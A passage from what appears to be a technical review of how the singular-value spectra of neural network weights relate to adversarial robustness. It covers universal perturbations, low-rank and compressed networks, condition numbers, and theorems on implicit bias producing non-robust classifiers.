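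This is the most direct link between a spectrum and particular perturbations, and it shows that singular vectors can be used to find damaging patterns. The singular values are a poorer guide to how damaging a pattern will be. The table gives the generalised singular value, which measures how strongly the pattern disturbs the layer, and the share of photographs for which the network's answer changed.

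| Layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, share fooled | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Next convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Second convolution after it | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third convolution after it | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value produced the most effective pattern. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values are still roughly in line with vulnerability across whole networks, since ResNet-50 had much smaller values and was harder to fool. But VGG-16 had larger values than VGG-19 in all four layers of the table, even though the best pattern for VGG-19 was more effective. Scale is part of the problem, because multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes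 the first layer's singular value ten times as large without changing a ReLU network's outputs.

The best patterns came from layers near the input and looked like textures made of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets think such patterns transfer because all these networks detect edges in their early layers. Engstrom and colleagues found instead that most of the fragility in VGG arises in later layers, but the two attacks differ. A universal pattern has to disturb every image in the same way. This is probably easier in layers that respond to simple edges than in later layers, whose Jacobians are likely to vary more between images.

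Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed a penalty on the Jacobians of early layers as a defence but did not test it. The closest test used the penalty on the input gradient, which gave an ImageNet classifier most of the benefit of adversarial training. That penalty reduces the network's sensitivity at real images. The spectral norms of the weights limit this sensitivity only loosely.

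## Are networks with low-rank weights more robust or less?

The largest singular value limits how far a layer can stretch a change in its input, but it doesn't show how much the layer stretches changes in other directions. Researchers have therefore also asked whether low rank protects a network. Some found that networks with low-rank weights resist attacks better, while others found that they resist them worse. The answer matters in practice because engineers often replace large weight matrices with low-rank ones to save memory and computation.

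### Removing directions that the data do not use

Langenberg and colleagues began with a theorem about a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf w$. Suppose all the data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input, and let $Q$ be the matrix that projects any input onto this subspace. Applying $Q$ first changes the classifier's weights from $\mathbf w$ to $Q\mathbf w$. Its answers on real data stay the same, because $Q\mathbf x=\mathbf x$ for every real input. But an attacker who can change each input by $\epsilon$ can now shift the score by $\epsilon\|Q\mathbf w\|_1$ instead of $\epsilon\|\mathbf w\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. According to the theorem, the projected classifier is at least as robust as the original if

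$$\bar s(Q\mathbf w)\le\bar s(\mathbf w),\qquad \bar s(\mathbf w)=\frac{\|\mathbf w\|_1}{\|\mathbf w\|_2}.$$

The ratio $\bar s$, which they call effective sparsity, is small when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

For example, suppose every real input has the form $(t,0)$ and the weights are $(1,1)$. Projection changes the weights to $(1,0)$. The score of every real input stays the same, but the most an attacker can change the score falls from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, because changing the second coordinate no longer has any effect.

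Without the condition on sparsity, projection can do harm. If every real input is a multiple of $(2,1,1,1,1)$ and the weights are $(1,0,0,0,0)$, projection changes the weights to $(0.5,0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25)$. The attacker's largest effect then rises from $\epsilon$ to $1.5\epsilon$. If the limit is instead on the length of the attacker's change, projection never does harm, because it cannot make $\mathbf w$ longer.

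The theorem covers only one kind of low-rank matrix, the projection onto the subspace that contains the data. It gives no reason to expect a benefit from a low-rank matrix that discards directions within that subspace.

The experiments used two small networks. One had five hidden layers of 20 units and classified handwritten digits. The other was a convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing. After ordinary training, changes of 0.05 per pixel made both networks misclassify nearly all the images they had classified correctly. Adversarial training lowered the effective rank most clearly in the first weight matrix of the digit network, and slightly in the clothing network.

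Langenberg and colleagues then tried to produce robustness without attacks, by adding a sparsity penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. In the clothing network, they kept the sparsity penalty constant and increased the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer from 0 to 0.5. Robustness improved significantly, while accuracy on clean images fell from 89.2% to 84.0%. This is their best evidence that low rank itself helps, since elsewhere its effect is hard to separate from that of sparsity. In the digit network, for instance, the sparsity penalty alone also lowered the effective rank.

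However, a nuclear norm penalty both lowers the rank and shrinks every singular value, including the largest. Effective rank does not depend on scale, so we cannot tell from it whether robustness improved because the weights had lower rank or because they were smaller.

### Changing the rank of a trained network

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested these claims on a larger network, ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the network normally, then for 15 more passes through the data, during which they periodically edited the singular values of each layer. To lower the rank, they set every singular value below a threshold to zero. To raise it, they capped the large singular values at a constant, which flattens the spectrum. They used the same measure of effective rank as Langenberg and colleagues and confirmed that both edits changed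 it as intended. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step attack.

| Training | Rank | Clean | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unedited | 94.66% | 31.98% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Raised | 93.66% | 22.01% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Lowered | 94.44% | 31.53% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | Unedited | 79.37% | 74.27% | 35.38% |
| Adversarial | Raised | 80.00% | 74.92% | 35.55% |
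| Adversarial | Lowered | 78.34% | 73.19% | 33.68% |

With adversarial training, rank made little difference. Lowering it reduced accuracy by 1.7 points at a perturbation size of 8/255, and raising it increased accuracy by 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, both changes reduced accuracy by about a point. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. It concludes that rank plays "little to no role" in how well image classifiers perform.

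That conclusion doesn't fit the results for ordinary training. Raising the rank lowered accuracy under the weaker attack by ten points, and by more than twelve in a version of the network without skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass it. The networks with higher rank were easier to fool, which agrees with Langenberg and colleagues. This is surprising because capping the largest singular values should make a layer less sensitive.

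Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, may be part of the reason. It rescales each channel of a layer's output to a fixed spread over the training data. Suppose a layer has the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1) and images vary mainly along the first direction. Capping the spectrum at 2 gives (2, 1, 1, 1). Normalisation then restores the original spread by multiplying everything by about five, giving roughly (10, 5, 5, 5). The layer is now as sensitive as before along the first direction, but five times as sensitive along directions in which images hardly vary.

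Goldblum and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot be complete. The same edit to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy under the weaker attack only slightly, from 17.5% to 17.0%. Either the effect depends on the data or the cap was less severe on CIFAR-100.

### Condition numbers

In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) trained low-rank networks from the start instead of editing trained ones. They wrote each weight matrix as $W=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have only $r$ columns and $S$ is an $r\times r$ matrix. An $n\times m$ matrix then needs $r(n+m+r)$ numbers instead of $nm$. They found that such networks can be as accurate as full-rank ones but easier to fool, and they attributed this to the condition number of the weight matrices, which is the largest singular value divided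 by the smallest non-zero one.

Their argument measures sensitivity relative to the sizes of the input and output:

$$R(f,\mathbf x;\boldsymbol\delta)=\frac{\|f(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta)-f(\mathbf x)\|}{\|f(\mathbf x)\|}\Big/\frac{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|}{\|\mathbf x\|},$$

where $f(\mathbf x)$ here stands for the list of scores. Unlike the spectral norm, this ratio stays the same when all the scores grow by a constant factor. The condition number of the whole network is the largest value of $R$ over all inputs and all very small perturbations. Savostianova and colleagues showed that it is at most the product of the condition numbers of the weight matrices and the nonlinearities. When they trained a small digit classifier, the condition numbers of its layers grew moderately at full rank but rose drastically under three methods of low-rank training.

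A high condition number is not necessarily dangerous, though. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has condition number 1, and a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.001 has condition number 1,000, yet neither can stretch a perturbation. The second matrix causes trouble only for certain inputs. It maps $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.001)$, so a change of 0.01 in the first entry of the input alters the output by ten times its length. The same change to $(1,0)$ alters the output by only 1%. The small singular value does harm if it nearly erases the information that matters. If that information lies along the first direction, the small value is harmless and may even help by suppressing changes that have nothing to do with the image.

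Replacing 0.001 with exactly zero hardly changes the matrix, but it lowers the condition number from 1,000 to 1, because the definition ignores zero singular values. The bound can then fail. Given the input $(0.001,1)$, the new matrix produces an output of length 0.001. Adding 0.001 to the first entry doubles the output but changes the input by only 0.1%, so the relative sensitivity is 1,000 while the condition number is 1. For a low-rank matrix, the bound is therefore guaranteed only for inputs with no component in the directions that the matrix maps to zero, and real images generally have such a component.

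Savostianova and colleagues also designed a training method that keeps the condition number low by moving all the singular values of $S$ into a narrow band around their root mean square after each update. The table shows their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, under a one-step attack that changes each value by 0.006, about one and a half brightness steps.

| Weight matrices | Parameters removed | Condition number | Clean | Attacked |
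|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary | 0% | Unrestricted | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Full, orthogonal (first method) | 0% | 1 | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Full, orthogonal (second method) | 0% | 1 | 85.84% | 41.24% |
| Low-rank | 50% | Unrestricted | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| Low-rank | 50% | At most 1.5 | 89.99% | 48.70% |
| Low-rank | 50% | At most 1.1 | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| Low-rank | 50% | 1 | 91.31% | 41.57% |

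Ordinary low-rank training lowered accuracy under attack by almost eight points, and restricting the condition number more than made up for the loss. But the condition number did not determine robustness by itself. The three networks with a condition number of exactly 1, the lowest possible value, all did worse than the ordinary network, and tightening the restriction from 1.1 to 1 lowered the low-rank network's accuracy under attack by more than ten points. The attack was also weak, so some of these differences might not appear under a stronger one.

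Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger loss. They trained VGG-16 on a collection of aerial photographs with a method that adjusts each layer's rank during training, which left about 5% of the original parameters. Accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged, at 93.92% compared with 94.40% for the full network. Under a one-step attack that limited the total length of the change to each image to 0.3, the low-rank network's accuracy was 43.39%, compared with 54.96% for the full network.

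They also attributed the loss of robustness to the condition number, but the increase in the largest singular value alone might explain it. In one layer, the singular values ranged from 1.86 down to 0.94 in the full network and from 2.78 down to 0.82 in the low-rank one. The condition number rose from 1.97 to 3.38, and about three-quarters of this rise (on a logarithmic scale) came from the largest singular value. The low-rank layer could therefore stretch a perturbation almost 50% more than the full one. Savostianova and colleagues had noted that the singular values of low-rank networks grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

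Schotthöfer and colleagues' remedy does not separate the two explanations either. They added the penalty

$$\mathcal R(S)=\|S^\top S-\alpha^2 I\|_F,\qquad \alpha^2=\frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r},$$

which is zero when all the singular values are equal. It raised accuracy under attack to 53.30%, close to that of the full network. But making the singular values more equal lowers the largest as well as raising the smallest, unless the weights grow overall.

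Low-rank networks look much more robust when the attack targets another network. Schotthöfer and colleagues made adversarial examples of length 0.1 for the full VGG-16, which classified 76.40% of them correctly, while the low-rank network classified 91.81% correctly. When they attacked the low-rank network directly with changes of the same length, its accuracy was only 72.41%. Low-rank training evidently gave the network different weaknesses from the full one but did not make it less vulnerable overall.

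### Concentrated weights

The most direct argument that low rank is harmful comes from Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They study compressibility, the property that lets an engineer discard most of a matrix at little cost. For the spectrum, they measure the share of the total that lies outside the $k$ largest singular values:

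$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma_{k+1}+\sigma_{k+2}+\cdots}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\cdots}.$$

With $k=1$, the spectrum (5, 5, 5, 5) has $\varepsilon=0.75$ and (10, 1, 1, 1) has $\varepsilon=0.23$, so the second is more compressible. A second number, $\beta$, describes the spread among the top $k$ values through $\sigma_k=(1-\beta)\,\sigma_1$. For a matrix with $h$ singular values, they prove that

$$\|W\|\le\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

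The bound holds because the top $k$ singular values are each at least $(1-\beta)\,\sigma_1$ and together make up a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the sum of all singular values (the nuclear norm). Hence $k(1-\beta)\,\sigma_1$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$ times the nuclear norm, and the nuclear norm is at most $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$. In the bound, $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and $k$ describe the shape of the spectrum, and the Frobenius norm describes its size.

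An upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same, so the theorem alone does not prove that compressible matrices stretch more. The definition of stable rank gives an exact relation:

$$\|W\|=\frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{\text{stable rank}}}.$$

Matrices with singular values (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 10, but the first can stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most 5, while the second can stretch it by 10. At a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank always means a larger spectral norm.

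Barsbey and colleagues tested this case in their first experiment, using a digit classifier with 400 hidden units. Like Langenberg and colleagues, they penalised the nuclear norm of the first weight matrix, but they also rescaled the matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm after every update, so the penalty could not shrink the weights as a whole. Accuracy under attack now fell sharply as the penalty increased. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the matrix's top singular vectors, and they changed the hidden activations more, relative to the activations' original size. We would expect both changes if the attack exploits a few directions that the matrix stretches strongly.

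The same trend appeared on CIFAR-10 when they restricted the rank by factorising the weight matrices, first in a fully connected network with a fixed Frobenius norm and then in a ResNet-18 with an ordinary penalty on large weights. They attacked the networks with an automated version of projected gradient descent, which is stronger than the one-step attacks in the condition-number studies. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, so lower clean accuracy did not explain the trend. In a network with two hidden layers whose rank they varied, a bound for the whole network had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack. This bound also accounts for how well the strongly stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up.

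Several other experiments concern neuron compressibility, a related property in which a few rows of a weight matrix are much larger than the others. Each row feeds one unit, so an engineer can delete the units with small rows. Units with large rows are good targets for an attack that changes every input slightly.

Adversarial training made networks more robust at every level of neuron compressibility, but the more compressible networks were still easier to fool. This weakness also carried over to a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to increasing levels of compressibility on CIFAR-100, froze all the layers except the last, and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The networks made more compressible in the first stage were less robust on CIFAR-10, although the second stage did not encourage compressibility.

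Universal perturbations gave a more specific test. If compressibility creates a few sensitive directions shared by all images, it should make universal perturbations more effective. Larger weights alone should make a network more sensitive without creating shared directions. Both predictions held in fully connected networks. Increasing compressibility at a fixed Frobenius norm made them more vulnerable to both ordinary and universal perturbations, while increasing the Frobenius norm without a compressibility penalty made them more vulnerable only to ordinary ones.

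Engineers who need a small network still face a trade-off. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the compressible network with units deleted never had better clean or robust accuracy than the full ordinary network. But when Barsbey and colleagues deleted many units from both networks, the compressible one kept considerably more of its accuracy. They improved the results after deletion by keeping the largest rows similar in size during training and using a better method to choose how many units to delete from each layer.

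### Compressed language models

The opposite seems to be true of language models. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed the 2023 language model LLaMA-2 13B to half its size using three kinds of low-rank factorisation, the simplest of which keeps only the largest singular values of each weight matrix. They tested the models on judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they compared accuracy on ordinary text with accuracy on text altered to mislead a model while largely preserving the meaning. They describe the effect of compression on robustness as "mixed but often positive", because the compressed models often lost less accuracy on the altered text than the original did.

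This is weaker evidence for low rank than it appears, because a smaller drop in accuracy does not imply higher accuracy under attack. If one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 70% to 50%, the second drops less but is less accurate on both clean and attacked text. The measure therefore favours models that were less accurate before the attack. Asante and colleagues also found that the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 generally lost more accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter ones, perhaps partly for the same reason.

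The altered text came from AdvGLUE++, an existing benchmark, so the changes weren't designed to fool the compressed models. The test resembles Schotthöfer and colleagues' experiment with borrowed attacks, in which the low-rank network did far better than the full one but worse when they attacked it directly. To learn whether compression makes language models harder to fool, researchers would have to design new attacks for each compressed model and measure its accuracy under them.

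### What each experiment held fixed

Much of the disagreement arises because other properties change along with the rank. The table shows four treatments applied to a matrix with the spectrum (5, 4, 3, 2).

| Treatment | New spectrum | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Largest singular value | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 7.35 | 2.16 | 5 | – |
| Set the two smallest values to zero | (5, 4, 0, 0) | 6.40 | 1.64 | 5 | Goldblum and colleagues, rank lowered |
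| Subtract 2 from every value | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 3.74 | 1.56 | 3 | Langenberg and colleagues |
| Subtract 2, then restore the Frobenius norm | (5.89, 3.93, 1.96, 0) | 7.35 | 1.56 | 5.89 | Barsbey and colleagues |
| Cap every value at 3 | (3, 3, 3, 2) | 5.57 | 3.44 | 3 | Goldblum and colleagues, rank raised |

The first three treatments all lower the stable rank, but the largest singular value stays the same in one, falls in another and rises in the third. Measured robustness mostly changes with the largest singular value. Truncating an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged. A nuclear-norm penalty, which subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value at each step, made networks more robust when the weights were free to shrink and less robust when the researchers held the Frobenius norm constant. Training a low-rank network from scratch holds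 neither norm constant, and the largest singular value rose in the layer that Schotthöfer and colleagues measured.

In one experiment, Barsbey and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on the size of the rows, without correcting for scale. This made the weights both smaller and more concentrated, which have opposite effects on robustness. As they increased the penalty, the effect of concentration eventually outweighed that of shrinking, and the networks became less robust. The improvement that Langenberg and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the strength of their penalties, or on their small networks and simple pictures.

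Robustness depends on which directions a matrix stretches as well as how much it stretches them, as the linear theorem shows. When Goldblum and colleagues capped the spectrum, the largest singular value fell, but the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network became easier to fool. Removing a direction that real images never use prevents an attacker from exploiting it, without reducing accuracy. But if the network relies on that direction, removing it may cause the network to stretch the remaining ones more.

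The effect of any of these changes also depends on the margins between class scores, which may shrink along with the singular values. An experiment to isolate the effect of rank would have to compare networks with the same margins and largest singular values, and attack each network directly.

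## Does ordinary training produce weights that are easy to fool?

In the rank experiments, researchers imposed a spectrum on the weights. Ordinary training also shapes the spectrum, although its objective has no term for it. A large network can usually fit its training data with many sets of weights, and gradient descent tends to reach some kinds rather than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias and usually credit it with helping large networks do well on new data. In several simple settings, however, they have proved that it also leads to networks that are easy to fool, even though robust ones exist.

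### Which weights training reaches

The main result on implicit bias comes from Lyu and Li and from Ji and Telgarsky, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on it. Suppose there are two classes, $y=\pm1$, and the sign of the network's output $N_\theta(\mathbf x)$ is its answer. Suppose also that multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, as in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If gradient descent with very small steps gets every training example right, the weights keep growing but their proportions settle. In the limit, they meet the first-order conditions for solving

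$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(\mathbf x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Training therefore favours small weights that still give every training example an output of at least 1 with the right sign, though the conditions don't guarantee the smallest possible weights. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, which helps robustness. For a network with hidden units, small weights don't necessarily keep the boundary far from the training examples.

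The same conditions suggest why trained weights might have low rank. They require the weight vector of each hidden unit $j$ to be a weighted sum of training inputs,

$$\mathbf w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,\mathbf x_i ,$$

where $v_j$ is the unit's output weight, $\lambda_i\ge0$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the unit is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is not. If all the units with positive output weights are active on the same examples, they all point in the same direction. If the same is true of the units with negative output weights, the first weight matrix has a rank of at most 2, however many units there are.

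Most proofs of such a bias concern linear networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reported that there was little work on nonlinear networks, but found low-rank weights in them too. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) credits Huh and colleagues, among others, with showing that deep networks tend towards low-rank solutions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved that when a network has one hidden layer and small starting weights, its learned features cluster around a few directions early in training, whatever the number of units.

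### Robust networks that training misses

Vardi and colleagues give an example with $d$ inputs and $d$ training examples. Example $i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in entry $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and half the examples belong to each class. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, give every example an output of exactly 1 or −1:

$$N(\mathbf x)=\sum_j y_j\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{2x_j}{\sqrt d}-1\Big),\qquad N'(\mathbf x)=\sum_j y_j\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{x_j}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

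In the first network, a unit responds only when its entry exceeds $\sqrt d/2$, so no change shorter than that can flip an answer. In the second, a unit responds to any positive entry, so an attacker can move the output from 1 to −1 by adding $4/\sqrt d$ to every entry that belongs to the wrong class, a change of length $2\sqrt2$. With 10,000 inputs, fooling the first network takes a change of length at least 50, while 2.83 is enough for the second.

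The second network has smaller weights, so the implicit bias favours it. Its weakness can't be detected from the spectrum, because the two weight matrices are multiples of each other and so have the same rank and condition number. The robust network even has the larger spectral norm. It gets its robustness from the offset of −1, which makes each unit ignore weak signals.

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers any $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular. If $p$ is the largest inner product between two points, in absolute value, $m$ may be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$. Each class must make up at least a share $c$ of the data. A robust network exists for such data, but in every network that training can converge to, a single perturbation flips the answer on all the training points. It is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i\mathbf x_i$, and its length is at most a constant times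 $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$. For a positive example, the proof subtracts this perturbation and argues as follows:

1. Every training example has an output of exactly 1 or −1, so there is no spare margin.
2. Each unit's weights are a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular training points. Subtracting the perturbation therefore lowers the input to every unit that supports the positive class.
3. It also raises the input to every unit that supports the negative class. The first part of the change brings all these units to the point of responding, and the rest raises their total response by at least 2.
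4. The output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or below.

The theorem covers only training examples, and at most about $d/3$ of them. In experiments with random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped at least 92% of the examples, even when there were $d^{1.5}$ of them. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. To get close to the theorem's limit, the researchers trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, much further than people train in practice.

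Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples and larger training sets. Their data form $k$ round clusters with nearly perpendicular centres $\boldsymbol\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, and each cluster has one label. They prove that trained networks classify new examples almost perfectly, even when they have far more weights than training examples. But a change along $\sum_j y_j\boldsymbol\mu_j$ with length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$ flips the answer on nearly all of these new examples. On the same data, a network with one unit per cluster can withstand any change of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

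The robust network is harder to fool because fewer directions affect its output. Near a given example, only one of its units is active, so only changes along one cluster's direction matter. A linear classifier with weights $\frac1d\sum_j y_j\boldsymbol\mu_j$ is sensitive to all $k$ directions, and small changes along each of them add up. Frei and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks share this weakness, because the weights of the units that support a class have large components along all of that class's clusters.

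The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on many inputs and on every network that training can reach. In this setting, the theorem explains both universal perturbations and transfer. It also supports Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example would be just as accurate on tight clusters, but fooling it would take a change proportional to $\sqrt d$.

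The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the theorem requires about 1.4 million input values even for two clusters with perpendicular centres. With a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, it allows nine clusters at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments with random points suggest the weakness also appears in data that falls well short of the proofs' assumptions.

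### Weights that training never changes

Networks can also be easy to fool because training leaves part of their weights unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the component of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

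Suppose every training input has the form $(t,0)$, so training can change only each unit's first weight. Two units are active near the input $(1,0)$. One has output weight 1 and starting weights $(0.1, 2)$, and the other has output weight −1 and starting weights $(0.3, -1)$. If training changes these starting weights to $(0.6, 2)$ and $(0.1, -1)$, the output at $(1,0)$ is 0.5, which has the correct sign. But lowering the second input by $s$ reduces the output by $3s$, so a change of 0.17 makes the output negative. If the second weights had started ten times smaller, an attacker would need a change of 1.67.

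In many dimensions, these leftover weights make the network sensitive in many directions at once. If $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions are perpendicular to the data and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active, the output's gradient in those directions almost certainly has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

This stays roughly constant as $d$ grows, while the length of a typical input grows as $\sqrt d$. Melamed and colleagues separately prove that a small change can flip the answer, since a large gradient alone does not guarantee it. Their proof uses a single direction that works for every input in the subspace, and it requires many more unused directions than hidden units. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the 98 directions that contain 90% of their variance, the proof would apply to networks with fewer than ten hidden units.

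For data in a flat subspace, the steepness assumed in the dimpled manifold model follows from these theorems. Removing the leftover weights would amount to the projection that Langenberg and colleagues studied, so in this case lowering the rank can make a network harder to fool.

Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies, smaller starting weights and a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, the penalty multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, they shrink to about 2% of their starting size after 80,000 steps. Networks trained with such penalties are usually still easy to fool, so leftover weights are unlikely to be the main cause. In experiments with three-layer networks, smaller starting weights also helped against unrestricted attacks but made almost no difference to attacks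 within the subspace.

### Small mixtures in every unit

Training can also add fragile patterns to the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, model an input as

$$\mathbf x=M\mathbf z+\boldsymbol\xi .$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ perpendicular features, $\mathbf z$ gives each feature's strength, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is noise. Each input contains only about $k$ of the features, but all $d$ contribute to the label to a similar extent. After ordinary training, many hidden units respond strongly to one feature and very weakly to nearly all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weak part a dense mixture. It accumulates because each gradient step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and every feature correlates with the label a little.

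For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, and each unit has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.002 on every other. An ordinary input of length 1 contains only a few features, with different signs, so the small weights typically change a unit's input by only about 0.002. An attacker can spread a change of length 0.1 evenly over all the features, with matching signs. The small weights then change the unit's input by 0.02, ten times as much, and the effects in different units add up.

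If there is one such unit for each feature, the weight matrix has one singular value of about 21 and 9,999 of about 1. The attack follows the top singular vector. Removing the mixtures makes all the singular values equal to 1. The rank stays at 10,000, but the stable rank rises from about 24 to 10,000. Real mixtures vary between units, but the example shows how training could create the concentrated spectra that Barsbey and colleagues found to be fragile.

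Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training in this model gives nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and nearly zero under small attacks. Neither overfitting nor overlap between features is the cause, because the result holds with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, and the features are perpendicular. The harmful direction does not depend on the starting weights, which explains why attacks transfer between networks.

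Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that adversarial training, even with a one-step attack, makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. The training removes the mixtures and leaves most of each unit's weights unchanged, which they call feature purification. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while most units' weights kept nearly the same direction. Some of this similarity is expected, because adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained network.

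### Changing the activation function

If implicit bias leads to fragile weights, changing the network might alter the bias. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, tried this on clustered data like Frei and colleagues', with $K$ perpendicular centres of length 1. They replaced the ReLU unit with

$$v\,\frac{\text{ReLU}(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x)^p}{\|\mathbf w\|^{p-1}},$$

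which is the ordinary unit when $p=1$. A larger $p$ weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from $\mathbf w$.

This changes which arrangement has the smallest weights. Suppose a class has ten clusters and the output at each centre must be 1. One unit pointing at the average of the centres needs $\frac12\|\theta\|^2 = 10^{p/2}$, while ten units, one for each cluster, need a total of 10. The single unit has the smaller value at $p=1$ (3.2 versus 10), the two arrangements are equal at $p=2$, and the separate units have the smaller total at $p=3$ (10 versus 31.6).

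The table compares three networks for 20 clusters, ten in each class. The last column gives the smallest change that can flip the answer at a cluster's centre.

| Units point at | Activation | Rank of first matrix | Largest singular value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | ReLU | 2 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| Cluster centres | ReLU | 20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Cluster centres | Power of 2 or more | 20 | 1 | 0.71 |

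The low-rank network is the easiest to fool, but raising the rank to 20 makes fooling it only a little harder. The last two networks have identical weights, so no measure of the weights' spectrum could explain why one is more than twice as hard to fool as the other.

Min and Vidal proved the robustness of networks they constructed by hand. They only conjectured that, from small starting weights, training leads ReLU networks to the class averages and networks with the new activation, with $p$ of 3 or slightly more, to the cluster centres. Their experiments supported this, and networks with the new activation were also much more robust on real datasets. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper that, according to its title, proves that gradient descent with very small steps learns robust classifiers for clusters of this kind.

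### Beyond one hidden layer

The non-robustness theorems all concern networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The result about small weights also covers some deeper networks, but not those with offsets in later layers, which break its assumption about scaling. There is some direct evidence that the conditions in this result describe trained networks. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), researchers have used these conditions to reconstruct dozens of training images almost perfectly from a network's weights, though such attacks have worked only with simple networks and at most a few thousand training examples.

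For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments, such as those by Melamed and colleagues on three-layer networks and by Allen-Zhu and Li on ResNet-34. Theory has advanced further for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies adversarial training with a limit on how much the attack can change each input. Gradient descent then tends towards the classifier with the largest margin under attack. The implicit bias favours robustness here because the training objective already includes the attack.

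## Does the spectrum of a network predict how it copes with distribution shift?

Most of the evidence on spectra concerns attacks, but a link to distribution shift might be more useful in practice. People often download a network someone else trained and apply it to their own data. If the network's singular values predicted how much accuracy it would lose on that data, they could choose between networks without labelling any of it.

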